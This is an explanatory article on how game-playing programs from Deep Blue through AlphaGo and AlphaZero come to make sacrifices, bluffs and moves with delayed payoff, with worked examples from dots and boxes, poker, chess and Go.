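# Sacrifice, bluffing and delayed payoff in game-playing AI, from Deep Blue to 2026

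## What sacrifice, bluffing and delayed payoff mean for a program trained to win

Game-playing AI is the branch of AI research that builds programs to play board, card and video games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces it to the first years of the computer. Claude Shannon presented a design for a chess program in 1949. Alan Turing wrote a chess program that his machine could not run, so he worked through its instructions by hand, taking about half an hour a move. The best programs now beat the best people at chess, Go, poker and most other games that researchers have taken up. Some well-known systems have reached only the level of strong human players, including DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy.

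Some of the play that wins these games looks patient or sly. A chess program gives up a pawn and wins thirty moves later. A poker program bets heavily on worthless cards. Giving up the pawn is a sacrifice, a move that gives up something countable (pieces, points, chips, territory) for a later advantage. A delayed payoff is a gain that arrives many moves after the action that made it possible. The newer systems developed these habits through training that, for the most part, scored only who won, rather than from rules written by programmers.

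### Learning from the result alone

Dots and boxes, a pencil-and-paper game, is small enough to show how this can happen. Two players take turns drawing a line between neighbouring dots on a grid. A player who draws the fourth side of a box takes it and has to move again. When all the lines are drawn, the player with more boxes wins. A draw is impossible on a grid with nine boxes.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error with numerical rewards. An episode is the period over which rewards are added up, here one game, and the return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode. In dots and boxes, a designer can set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and for every event during the game, including completing a box. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*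 (2018), explains why intermediate gains should earn no reward. An agent rewarded for capturing chess pieces might find a way to capture them but lose the game.

Training usually adjusts a policy, a value function, or both. The policy gives each available action a probability. The value function estimates the expected final result from a position, which with these rewards is the chance of winning. In Dots and Boxes, a three-by-three grid has 24 lines, each drawn or undrawn, so there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible patterns, and a computer can store a value for each in a table. Chess has around 10^47 positions by Plaat's figure and Go around 10^170, too many for a table, so a neural network estimates the values by generalising from positions in its training to new ones.

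*Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes how such a table fills up. Its example is noughts and crosses, but the procedure suits dots and boxes just as well. Won positions start at 1, lost positions at 0 and all others at 0.5. The agent mostly chooses the move that leads to the highest entry, and now and then a random one. After each of its non-random moves it shifts the entry for the earlier position a small way towards the entry for the later one:

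V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α [V(later) − V(earlier)]

With a step size α of 0.1, the estimated value of the last position before a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The next time a game goes through the same positions, the value of the one before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, the results come to affect the values of positions far from the end. This is one answer to the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result.

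Suppose all nine boxes are still open and fall into two chains, one of four boxes and one of five. Once a player draws a line in a chain, the other player can take every box in it, one after another. The opponent has to open one of the chains and opens the chain of four. If the agent takes all four boxes, it has to move again, which opens the chain of five, and it loses 5–4. It can instead take two boxes and draw the line that closes off the remaining two as a pair. The opponent takes the pair with a single line, then has to move again and open the chain of five, so the agent wins 7–2.

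Good players know this trick, but an agent can learn it without being told. Its table entries shift as the position with two boxes left over keeps leading to wins and the one with four boxes in hand to losses. Sutton and Barto observe the same thing in noughts and crosses, where their agent learns to set up wins several moves ahead against a shortsighted opponent without modelling that opponent or explicitly searching future sequences of moves.

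Many programs also search, which means they try out future moves during play before choosing one. In the position above only ten lines remain, so a program could search to the end of the game. A chess position offers about 35 moves and a Go position about 250, so programs for those games search only some way ahead and use the value function to evaluate the positions where they stop.

The agent also needs an opponent, and in self-play that opponent is a copy or earlier version of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A reckless move can keep a high value against a fixed, weak player who never punishes it, whereas a copy that is also learning may come to punish it. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon was an early success of self-play. It began with random play and, by Plaat's account, reached the level of an intermediate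 human player from self-play alone, then world-class level in 1992 with the help of hand-crafted heuristics and a simple search. Self-play carries no general guarantee of such success, and Zhang and colleagues list convergence to inferior strategies among its known limitations.

Many training schemes multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay before the reward arrives. Plaat sets γ to 1 for chess and Go, so a win counts the same however long it takes. A lower γ makes a distant win count for less, and the horizon is the stretch of game time over which rewards still carry noticeable weight in training. Horizons became a practical concern with OpenAI Five, a program for the long video game Dota 2.

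### Losing a pawn and losing expected result

Chess players measure material, the pieces a player still has, by giving each piece a fixed value, commonly 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Suppose a program can choose between a move that wins a pawn and leaves a 55% chance of winning the game, and a move that loses a pawn and leaves a 62% chance. For now, this example ignores draws and counts a win as +1 and a loss as −1.

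| Move | Change in material | Chance of winning | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins a pawn | +1 | 55% | 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10 |
| Loses a pawn | −1 | 62% | 0.62 − 0.38 = +0.24 |

Winning the pawn is better by two points of material, but losing it is better by 0.14 in expected result, or seven more wins in every hundred games. Someone who counts pieces will describe the choice as a loss now for a gain later. The program compares 0.10 with 0.24 and takes the larger number. Pawns were never part of its reward, so training gave it no reason to value the one it loses. By the program's own measure, the gain is immediate, because the chance of winning is 62% as soon as the move is made.

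When a game can be drawn, the move most likely to win may not have the best expected result. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a move that wins 55% of the time and draws the rest has an expected result of 0.55, while one that wins 62% and loses the rest has only 0.24. "Expected result" is therefore a better name than "chance of winning" for what these programs maximise.

Real evaluations can be much more lopsided than 55 against 62. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess-playing neural network on a puzzle whose solution is a rook sacrifice. The network's value output gives a 97.9% chance of winning after the sacrifice, but a 73.6% and a 63.3% chance of losing after two safer rook moves. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, rates those safer moves as nearly even, at −0.05 and −0.15 pawns. The network's estimate was right for the sacrifice and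 too low for the alternatives. A value function only estimates the expected result, so the claim that a program gives up nothing it was trained to value holds only as far as the estimate is right. A program that gives away a rook because of a bad estimate has blundered, losing material and worsening its expected result.

The chess master Rudolf Spielmann also distinguished sham sacrifices from real ones. A sham sacrifice forces checkmate or wins the material back within a few moves. In a real sacrifice, the compensation is harder to determine precisely. A program that counts only material can find a sham sacrifice if its search reaches the point where the material comes back. To find a real one, it needs a better way to evaluate positions than counting pieces.

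### Three behaviours that people call patience

Descriptions of game-playing programs use "patient" for at least three different behaviours. One is accepting a countable loss, as with the pawn above. Another is declining an available gain. The agent that leaves two free boxes in dots and boxes does this without losing anything it already had. The third is hiding strength or weakness from an opponent, in games like poker.

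Hiding comes in two forms. A player bluffs by acting with a weak hidden holding as they would with a strong one, so that the opponent cannot tell which they have. A player slow-plays, or traps, by acting weak with a strong holding so that the opponent commits more later. According to *The emergence of bluff in poker-like games* (2009), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, identified both motives in their analysis of poker. *Bayesian Poker* (2013), which describes an early poker program, explains that a player overstates a hand to drive out opponents who hold better cards, and understates one ("sandbagging") to keep opponents with worse cards in the game and take more of their money.

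Of sacrificing, holding back and bluffing, only bluffing requires hidden information. Players can sacrifice or hold back in chess and dots and boxes, where both sides see the whole position. An opponent may miss the reason for a sacrifice, but can work it out from the board. In poker, a player can't work out the opponent's cards by calculation alone.

The behaviours can also coincide. A poker player who slow-plays a strong hand conceals it by forgoing a bet that might have won chips at once. But a successful bluff often involves no waiting, since the opponent folds and the bluffer takes the chips, so "patient" seems a poor word for it, whether or not "deceptive" fits.

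### Hidden information and randomised play

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, Go or dots and boxes, players move one at a time, and each knows the current position and everything that led to it. Backgammon also qualifies, because it involves chance but hides nothing. Any other game has imperfect information. The usual example is Texas hold'em, where players cannot see their opponents' private cards. Games with simultaneous moves also have imperfect information, because each player chooses without knowing the other's choice.

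Matching pennies is about the simplest game of that sort. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then show it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match and loses a penny to Odd if they differ. If Even chooses heads with probability p, Even's average gain per round is 2p − 1 when Odd plays heads and 1 − 2p when Odd plays tails. At p = 0.7, if Odd notices the habit, Odd can play tails every time and win 0.4 pennies a round on average. Only p = 0.5 leaves Odd nothing to exploit, and by the same reasoning Odd must also play heads half the time to leave Even nothing to exploit.

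Half-and-half is therefore an equilibrium strategy here, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to depart from it. Such strategies are often randomised. Half-and-half is safe, but it wins nothing on average against an opponent who plays heads every time, whereas always matching that opponent would win a penny a round.

Bluffing rests on the same logic. If a player bets only on strong hands, the opponent can fold to every bet and the strong hands earn very little. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes a player who never bluffs as exploitable. But if a player bets on every hand, opponents learn to call. There is a bluffing rate between these extremes that an opponent cannot profit from knowing, and in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, it can be calculated exactly. Programmers can also set a rate by hand, as in *Bayesian Poker*, where the program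 made outright bluffs in the last round of betting with a probability of 5%. The later poker programs got their rates from training.

Hidden information also causes problems for the kind of search that works in chess. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. The best policy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does so, rock loses 1 point 40% of the time and wins 2 points 20% of the time, which averages to zero. Paper and scissors also average to zero. A program that looks one move ahead therefore finds that all three actions have the same value, which gives it no way to work out the 40-40-20 policy. Yet if it always played rock, the opponent would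 switch to paper and rock would start to lose, because the value of an action depends on how often the player chooses it. This difficulty does not arise in two-player games of perfect information where one side's win is the other's loss, because every position in them has a single value under best play by both sides.

Brown and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that shows how little secrecy bluffing needs. In the first game, two players each hold a card from a 52-card deck that only they can see, and they can fold, call or raise. In the second game, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for every card they might hold, 156 numbers in all, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual card. The two games are strategically identical, on the standard assumption that each player knows the other's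 policy. Bluffing still works in the second game because the opponent knows how often the player will raise with the worst cards but cannot tell whether a particular raise is a bluff.

These definitions leave two questions open. The first is how training on final results produces sacrifices, bluffs and traps in games with far too many positions to list in a table, where dozens or thousands of actions may separate a decision from its payoff. The second is what we can infer from such play about patience outside a game. An agent trained in episodes collects its return within the episode, and in Sutton and Barto's formulation the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. A program can therefore wait sixty moves for its reward without having a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal whose satisfaction depends on what happens after the episode that training scores.

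## From counting material to estimating the chance of winning: Deep Blue in 1997 and AlphaGo in 2016

In his 1996 essay *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, called computers "notoriously materialistic" because they evaluated positions mainly by counting pieces. This described the chess programs of earlier decades well. Plaat explains that they had two parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search looked ahead to a set depth, measured in ply (one ply is one move by one side). The evaluation function scored each position at the end of the search, mostly on material. The program then worked backwards, assuming that each side would always choose the move with the best score for itself, a procedure called minimax.

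A program built this way can find a sham sacrifice whose gain appears within the moves it searches, but it can also give up a pawn for no good reason.

### The horizon effect

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and a former world champion of correspondence chess, named this second behaviour the horizon effect. *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) gives an example in which White is about to lose a bishop. A black pawn attacks the bishop, which has only one square to retreat to, and another black pawn can then advance and trap it there.

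The program in the example searches three ply: its own move, Black's reply and its own next move. It then follows any captures until the position is quiet, so it doesn't stop halfway through an exchange. If White retreats the bishop at once, Black's pawn advances within the three ply, and the program correctly finds that it will lose the bishop, worth three pawns.

The program searches for a line that loses less material and finds a pawn move in the centre that attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the central pawn. White then retreats the bishop, which completes the three-ply search. Beyond that depth the program considers only captures, so it does not examine the non-capturing advance that traps the bishop. It therefore evaluates the bishop as safe and the loss as one pawn.

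On the next turn the threat is still there, so the program gives up a rook for a bishop, which loses the equivalent of two more pawns and only delays the loss again. Then it loses the trapped bishop anyway. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Human players learned to provoke the error. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, first published in German in 1983, Frederic Friedel (2020) describes a lost position in which he, as White, could capture a knight stuck in the corner. He moved his king away instead. His opponent, a popular chess computer of the time, could have won by ignoring the knight, but it gave up two pawns to delay losing it, and the game became a draw.

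Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain too early. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion, and two quiet bishop moves would force it through. A three-ply search doesn't reach that far, so the program pushes the pawn at once and wins only a knight for it. Berliner thought a program should treat such a pawn like money in the bank. A minimax search with a short horizon can't do that, because a larger gain beyond the horizon doesn't affect the scores it compares.

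Giving up the pawn to "save" the bishop looks just like a sound sacrifice by White, but it is a blunder whose consequences lie beyond the search horizon, so the evaluation misses them. Searching deeper makes such errors rarer, but Berliner argued that it could not eliminate them, since some threats would always lie just beyond the horizon.

### Deep Blue's bishop move

By 1997 chess programs could look much further ahead. IBM's Deep Blue ran on 512 purpose-built chess chips and evaluated about 200 million positions a second, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), a report on its second match with Kasparov. It also measured much more than material. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell, who worked on Deep Blue's evaluation function, recalls that the 1997 chips could recognise around 8,000 patterns. The team gave each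 pattern an initial value from experience, then adjusted the values after watching the machine play, with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin pointing out suspicious moves. Deep Blue could therefore trade a pawn for a better position whenever the values people had set made the patterns worth more than the pawn.

Deep Blue had already surprised Kasparov with a pawn offer in the first game of their 1996 match. In his essay he wrote that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table". He then learned that Deep Blue had calculated far enough ahead to win the pawn back six moves later. In Spielmann's terms, it was a sham sacrifice. A year later, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov described the decision as "based strictly on the machine's calculations".

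The rematch took place in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, in which Deep Blue's 37th move became famous. Playing White, Deep Blue could have moved its queen to b6, apparently winning pawns. It moved a bishop to e4 instead, which shut down Black's chances of counterplay. *A new era*, a book by Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich from Kasparov's side of the match, credits the machine's play in this game with "infinite patience". Kasparov said the machine had declined a decisive short-term advantage, "showing a very human sense of danger". He also suggested that a human player might have intervened.

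There is a simpler explanation in Deep Blue's log. In the computer chess forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt reproduces the log entries for this move. The scores appear to be in hundredths of a pawn.

| Search depth in the log | Queen to b6 | Bishop to e4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53 | not preferred |
| 10 | 55 | not preferred |
| 11 | 32 | 37 |

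Through depth 10, Deep Blue rated the "greedy" queen move highest, which was the move everyone expected from a computer. At depth 11, the queen move's score fell by almost half, and the bishop move scored higher by a twentieth of a pawn.

Experts disagree about what the deeper search found. Schaeffer and Plaat write that the queen move did win material but gave Kasparov significant compensation. Hyatt argues that it didn't win a pawn, and that his own program, Crafty, made the same switch from the queen move to the bishop move on later hardware. Either way, the switch came from calculation and can be explained without a human helper. Campbell makes a similar point in the oral history, saying that by 2005 other programs could reproduce practically every Deep Blue move, given enough time.

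Deep Blue's thinking time also added to the suspicion. Schaeffer and Plaat report that the bishop move took about 15 minutes, five times the normal allowance. But the log's timer reads 199, a little over three minutes if it counts seconds, and Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the 15-minute think two moves earlier, so the long pause probably came then.

Kasparov resigned game 2 after White's 45th move, and analysts soon found that he could have drawn by checking the white king indefinitely. He couldn't understand how a machine capable of the bishop move had overlooked the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat argue that the advantages of the bishop move lay within Deep Blue's search horizon, while the draw lay a few ply beyond it. A strong human player who understood the bishop move would probably notice the draw too, but a search that finds one won't necessarily find the other.

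### A bug that looked like a plan

The other puzzling move came at the end of game 1, which Kasparov was winning. On its 44th move Deep Blue put a rook on d1, where it did nothing to stop his advancing pawns. The game ended one move later. A chess player might suppose that Deep Blue had found that every alternative also lost, which would have required an extraordinarily deep search.

Two members of the team give a different reason. Campbell, in a broadcast carried by UA Little Rock Public Radio (2014), says that a bug made the program play a random move. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, agrees in his memoir *Behind Deep Blue*. In passages quoted by another member of Hyatt's forum, Hsu writes that Deep Blue had selected a different rook move, which would have prolonged the game. The same bug, which involved how the program managed its time, had made a smaller version of the machine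 lose a pawn in a training match. Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it that night.

The evidence that Deep Blue had a bug is strong, but the bug's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. The claim that it won the match is a guess about his state of mind. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move, and he thinks Kasparov came to overestimate the machine and so failed to look for the draw in game 2. The statistician Nate Silver has made a similar argument. Hyatt accepts that there was a bug but calls the psychological story "idle speculation". After the match, Kasparov himself named game 2 as the decisive one.

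Campbell's team often made the opposite mistake of assuming that a good move was a bug. When Deep Blue played a move that looked plainly wrong, they would investigate and sometimes find that every other move lost or made the position much worse. Neither the team nor its opponents could tell a deep move from a bug without checking the program's log.

### How AlphaGo evaluated a position

Deep Blue's method did not transfer to Go. Go players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory, and all stones have the same value, so a program cannot count material as it does in chess, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. The large number of legal moves also makes a deep minimax search impractical. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations instead of trying them all. Early versions judged a position by playing many quick, partly random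 games from it to the end and counting the wins. Programs improved greatly but remained weaker than the best professionals.

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, combined this search with neural networks. David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described it in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016). They built it in three stages:

1. They trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from human games, to predict the move that a strong player would make. It predicted correctly 57% of the time.
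2. They made a copy of that network and improved it by self-play. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They used the improved copy to generate 30 million games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict the winner from the position alone.

During a game, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations before each move. A simulation started from the current position and went down the tree of moves already explored, at each step choosing the move a with the highest value of

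Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the earlier simulations that tried move a, on a scale from −1 to +1. P(a) is the probability the policy network assigned to it. N is the number of simulations through the position, n(a) is the number that chose a, and c is a constant. Early on, the search favors moves that the policy network rates as likely. As simulations accumulate, the second term shrinks for moves that have already been tried many times, and the choice depends increasingly on Q(a).

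When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it with the value network and with one fast game played to the end, then averaged the two results. It used that average to update its estimate for every move along the path. When its search time ran out, it played the move that the simulations had chosen most often.

AlphaGo computed P(a) with the original network trained on human games, because that network worked better in the search than the stronger self-play copy. AlphaGo's developers suggested this was because human players consider a wider variety of promising moves. The version that played Lee Sedol in March 2016 had larger networks and further training but kept this overall design.

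### Slack moves

The reward in stage 2 doesn't include the margin, so a win by half a point earns +1, the same as a win by 50.5 points. Margins include half points because White receives 7.5 points for moving second. If AlphaGo is ahead as Black and can either attack a white group or defend its own territory, the better move under this reward is the one more likely to win the game, even if the other could win by more points.

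| Move | If it goes well | If it goes badly | Average margin | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | wins by 21.5 (90%) | loses by 10.5 (10%) | +18.30 | +0.80 |
| Defend | wins by 1.5 (98%) | loses by 0.5 (2%) | +1.46 | +0.96 |

AlphaGo would defend where a player who wanted as many points as possible would attack. It would give up nearly 17 points on average to win eight more games in every hundred. Go players call a move slack when it gains less than it could, and professional commentators often used the word for AlphaGo's play when it was ahead. In many chess sacrifices the player later regains the material, but AlphaGo gives up these points permanently in exchange for a safer win.

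Some slack moves don't make a win any safer, though. If ten moves all win about 99% of the time, the differences between them may be smaller than the error in AlphaGo's estimates. It may then pick one that wastes five points for no benefit, since its training gave those points no value. Someone watching the game can't tell these moves from the ones that do make a win safer.

The final score is therefore a poor guide to how close a game was. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, in the first of three games. It also won the other two.

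### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it down towards the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of the move from two members of the AlphaGo team. Silver recalls that players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some people wondered whether the operator had misplaced the stone. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues in London, remembers an hour or two of discussion about what AlphaGo's plan could be.

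Players usually object to a fifth-line shoulder hit because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the fourth line. In return the player gets influence over the centre, which is harder to count and brings a benefit later, if at all. In that respect the move resembles a real sacrifice in chess. Silver calls it brilliant and says it won the game, although one move among more than 200 can rarely win a game by itself.

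Silver told Cade Metz of *Wired* that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. This figure came from the network that predicts human moves, and is not an estimate of the move's chance of success. AlphaGo could still choose the move because its search formula gives untried moves a bonus that grows with the number of simulations. With c set to 5, as in the 2016 paper, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.05 after 10,000 simulations. After a million, the bonus is 0.5, a quarter of the range between a certain loss and a certain win. A long enough search will therefore try the move and, if the results are good, keep returning to it.

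Lee's 78th move in game 4 exposed the weakness of the same arrangement. AlphaGo had been winning when he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre. According to Metz, AlphaGo had given this move, too, a probability of about one in 10,000. Because it was the opponent's move, AlphaGo had to find it further down the search tree, in positions that each received only a fraction of the simulations. With so few simulations, the low probability probably kept the search from examining the move properly.

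AlphaGo answered badly, then played for about eight moves to protect a lead it no longer had. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported during the game that the value network's estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning was still around 70% at move 79 and collapsed only at about move 87.

After the collapse, AlphaGo played a series of moves that puzzled commentators. Several were forcing moves, threats that Lee could answer easily and that left Black worse off than before. One explanation is that AlphaGo's reward ignored the margin of defeat. A loss by 30 points was no worse than a loss by one, so it had no reason to avoid wasting points. A forcing move also uses up two ply, the threat and the answer, and can push the opponent's decisive continuation deeper into the tree, where the search examines it less thoroughly. Berliner's program did something similar with its bishop. Replacing the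 count of material with an estimate of the chance of winning had not eliminated the horizon effect. AlphaGo resigned after Lee's 180th move.

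## AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, 2017 to 2026: sacrifices that pay off many moves later

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with one method, and learned each from self-play without human games. DeepMind announced it in December 2017 and released ten games in which it beat the chess engine Stockfish. In several, AlphaZero gave up pawns or a piece and gained little that could be counted until ten or twenty moves later. At the time, Stockfish still scored positions much as Deep Blue had, with features and weights that people had chosen.

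### How the final result reaches a sacrifice

AlphaZero uses one neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network produces a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 to +1. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, explain how they trained it. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, searching before every move. The end of the game gives a result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

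l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the value output is close to the game's actual result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match π, the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. The third penalizes large parameters.

AlphaZero's training loss has no term for a lost pawn. The network takes the board as input, so it can detect that a pawn is missing, but the missing pawn affects the value only through the results that follow. Suppose that in training AlphaZero reaches a hundred positions where it is a pawn down but has active pieces, and it wins 50 of the games, draws 30 and loses 20. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the value that minimises the squared error is the average result, 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. If in a hundred other positions it keeps the pawn but has cramped pieces, and it wins 30, draws 50 and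 loses 20, the average is 0.10. The network therefore learns to rate the positions with active pieces higher, despite the missing pawn.

The policy output learns from the search. If the network at first gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the simulations that try it return good values, the search may use 320 of its 800 simulations on that move. The training target for the move is then 40%, and training moves the network's probability towards that figure. The next search in a similar position will start with the sacrifice as a serious candidate.

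Every position in a game receives the same z. If AlphaZero gives up a pawn on move 30 and wins on move 80, the position after the sacrifice gets the full +1, with no discount for the delay. This form of credit assignment is crude, because blunders in a won game also get +1, but it works because the errors average out over many games. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours of chess training, according to *Game Changer* (2019), a book that grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Women's International Master Natasha Regan wrote with DeepMind's cooperation. At the start, the moves were random and almost every game was a draw. The occasional win gave the network its first information about which positions were good.

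In training, the network also learns that material matters, since the side with more of it usually wins. Piece values fitted to the results of AlphaZero's own games are close to the textbook ones: about 3 pawns for a knight, 3.3 for a bishop, 5.6 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. But these are averages over many positions, and the network can depart from them in any one position. Matthew Lai, who worked on AlphaZero, told Sadler and Regan that programmers of traditional engines have to give ideas such as piece mobility low weights, because the engines apply them almost everywhere. A neural network can learn to give mobility a large weight in just the positions where it decides the game.

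### Two pawns down and rated the favourite

In a match, AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching with the trained network. It uses AlphaGo's search formula, which adds a bonus to each move's average result and shrinks that bonus as simulations try the move. The chess writer Albert Silver points out in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018) that AlphaZero, unlike AlphaGo, searches more widely as the number of simulations grows. It does this by slowly increasing c, the factor that scales the bonus. AlphaZero also drops the fast games that AlphaGo played to the end, and uses only the network's value output to estimate each new position a simulation reaches.

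Sadler and Regan print the search's figures for one move of a 2018 game against Stockfish that they call "Exactly how to attack". Playing White, AlphaZero had given up two pawns in the opening and was choosing its 30th move. These were the four moves it had examined most after the first 64 positions or so, with expected score on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win:

| Move | Network's probability | Share of simulations | Expected score |
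|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop to d3 | 29.8% | 19.4% | 0.601 |
| Bishop to f3 | 18.8% | 13.4% | 0.645 |
| Pawn to c6 | 16.2% | 10.4% | 0.773 |
| Pawn to d5 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 0.871 |

The network initially ranked the bishop move to d3 highest. With 64 simulations and c at 1.25, the formula scores that move at about 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83 and the pawn move to d5 at about 0.87 + 0.17 = 1.04, so further simulations shift to d5. The formula has no term for the two missing pawns. Silver and colleagues followed the same search up to a million simulations. AlphaZero also considered c6 before playing d5, which let Black capture the pawn but opened a diagonal towards the black king.

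AlphaZero's overall estimate for the position was 0.657, which favoured its own side even though it was two pawns down. Sadler and Regan caution against reading this figure as a chance of winning, because it could mean 66% wins and 34% losses, or 31% wins and 69% draws.

The figure is also lower than the 0.871 for the best move, because AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has searched, whereas Stockfish takes the score of the single best line. Sadler and Regan think this averaging steers AlphaZero towards positions with many promising continuations, even before it has found one that wins by force.

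The chess journalist Colin McGourty (2018) reports in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Sadler counts seven pawn sacrifices by AlphaZero in this game. Demis Hassabis described it as "like chess from another planet".

### The match with Stockfish

Critics of the ten games from 2017 objected that Stockfish had played with too little memory and a fixed minute per move. DeepMind therefore ran a longer match, with three hours per side for each game and 15 extra seconds per move. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still scored higher with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, on Chess.com, that Stockfish began to outscore AlphaZero only when it had 30 times as much thinking time.

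The famous sacrifices come from a small and favourable sample. Silver and colleagues write only that AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage "in several games", and 84% of the match games were draws. AlphaZero won 62 (28%) of the 220 games in the Chessgames database entry *AlphaZero (Computer)*, compared with 15.5% in the main match, though the entry also includes games from other matches that began from set openings. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had helped the Deep Blue team, looked at a handful of the new games and called them a "mixed bag" (*GM Joel Benjamin's analysis of the match AlphaZero vs. Stockfish*).

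Some of the sacrifices did not lead to a win. In a game annotated in *Game Changer pawn sacrifices and knight manoeuvres*, from the Delancey UK Schools Chess Challenge, AlphaZero, playing Black, gave up two pawns to Stockfish on moves 14 and 15 to bring a knight across the board towards the white king. The attack looked dangerous enough that Stockfish gave back some material to slow it down, and the game ended in a draw, according to the same organisation.

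### A pawn for a boxed-in king

Sadler and Regan call another win from 2018 "Endgame class". The game began with the Berlin Defence, which McGourty says had become AlphaZero's most frequent opening in self-play by the end of training. After 30 moves each side had six pawns, two rooks and two minor pieces. AlphaZero, playing Black, had a far-advanced pawn on a3, which Sadler considered one of its strongest assets.

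AlphaZero abandoned that pawn. It advanced pawns on the other side of the board while a white knight went to collect it:

1. On move 33 the knight captured on a3, which put Black a pawn down.
2. On move 34 Black's g-pawn reached g3. Together with the pawn on h4, it shut the white king in near the corner and restricted White's bishop.
3. On move 40 Black won a pawn back, but two moves later it let White take another.
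4. On move 46 a black bishop came to c4 and closed the king's last way out.
5. On move 50 a black rook captured on a2, and material was level again, 17 moves after the original loss.

Stockfish resigned on move 57 with material still level. Black had a passed pawn on the c-file, which no white pawn could stop, and White's king and knight were too far away to help. The sacrifice therefore worked because of the position of White's king, and regaining the pawn mattered little. Sadler later used other engines to check a natural alternative for White on move 40, and they couldn't find clear equality there either, although White was still a pawn up.

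### A bishop for a pawn

AlphaZero made a larger sacrifice in a French Defence game from the first ten wins. On move 30, playing White, it captured a pawn on g6 with a bishop, leaving both that bishop and a knight open to capture. After the exchanges, White had lost a bishop and a knight for a bishop and a pawn, a net loss of two pawns by the usual values. White then advanced a pawn to f5 and then f6. Black's remaining bishop was behind Black's own pawns and had hardly any useful squares.

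White retreated its king and rook to make room for the queen rather than attacking at once, then allowed an exchange of queens. It won a second pawn on move 42 and a third on move 52, when Stockfish resigned. The third pawn made material even for the first time since the sacrifice, 22 moves earlier.

Members of a computer chess forum analysed the game with their own engines in the thread *AlphaZero: The 10 Top Shots*. They looked at an alternative for Black on move 37, when White was still two pawns down. One member's copy of Stockfish gave White a 2-pawn advantage at a depth of 35 ply and more than 3.5 at 43. Another engine still showed only about half a pawn at depth 39 after nearly three hours. A search based on handcrafted evaluation could confirm the sacrifice, but it had to look very far ahead, even when it started seven moves after the sacrifice.

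### How other engines rate the sacrifices

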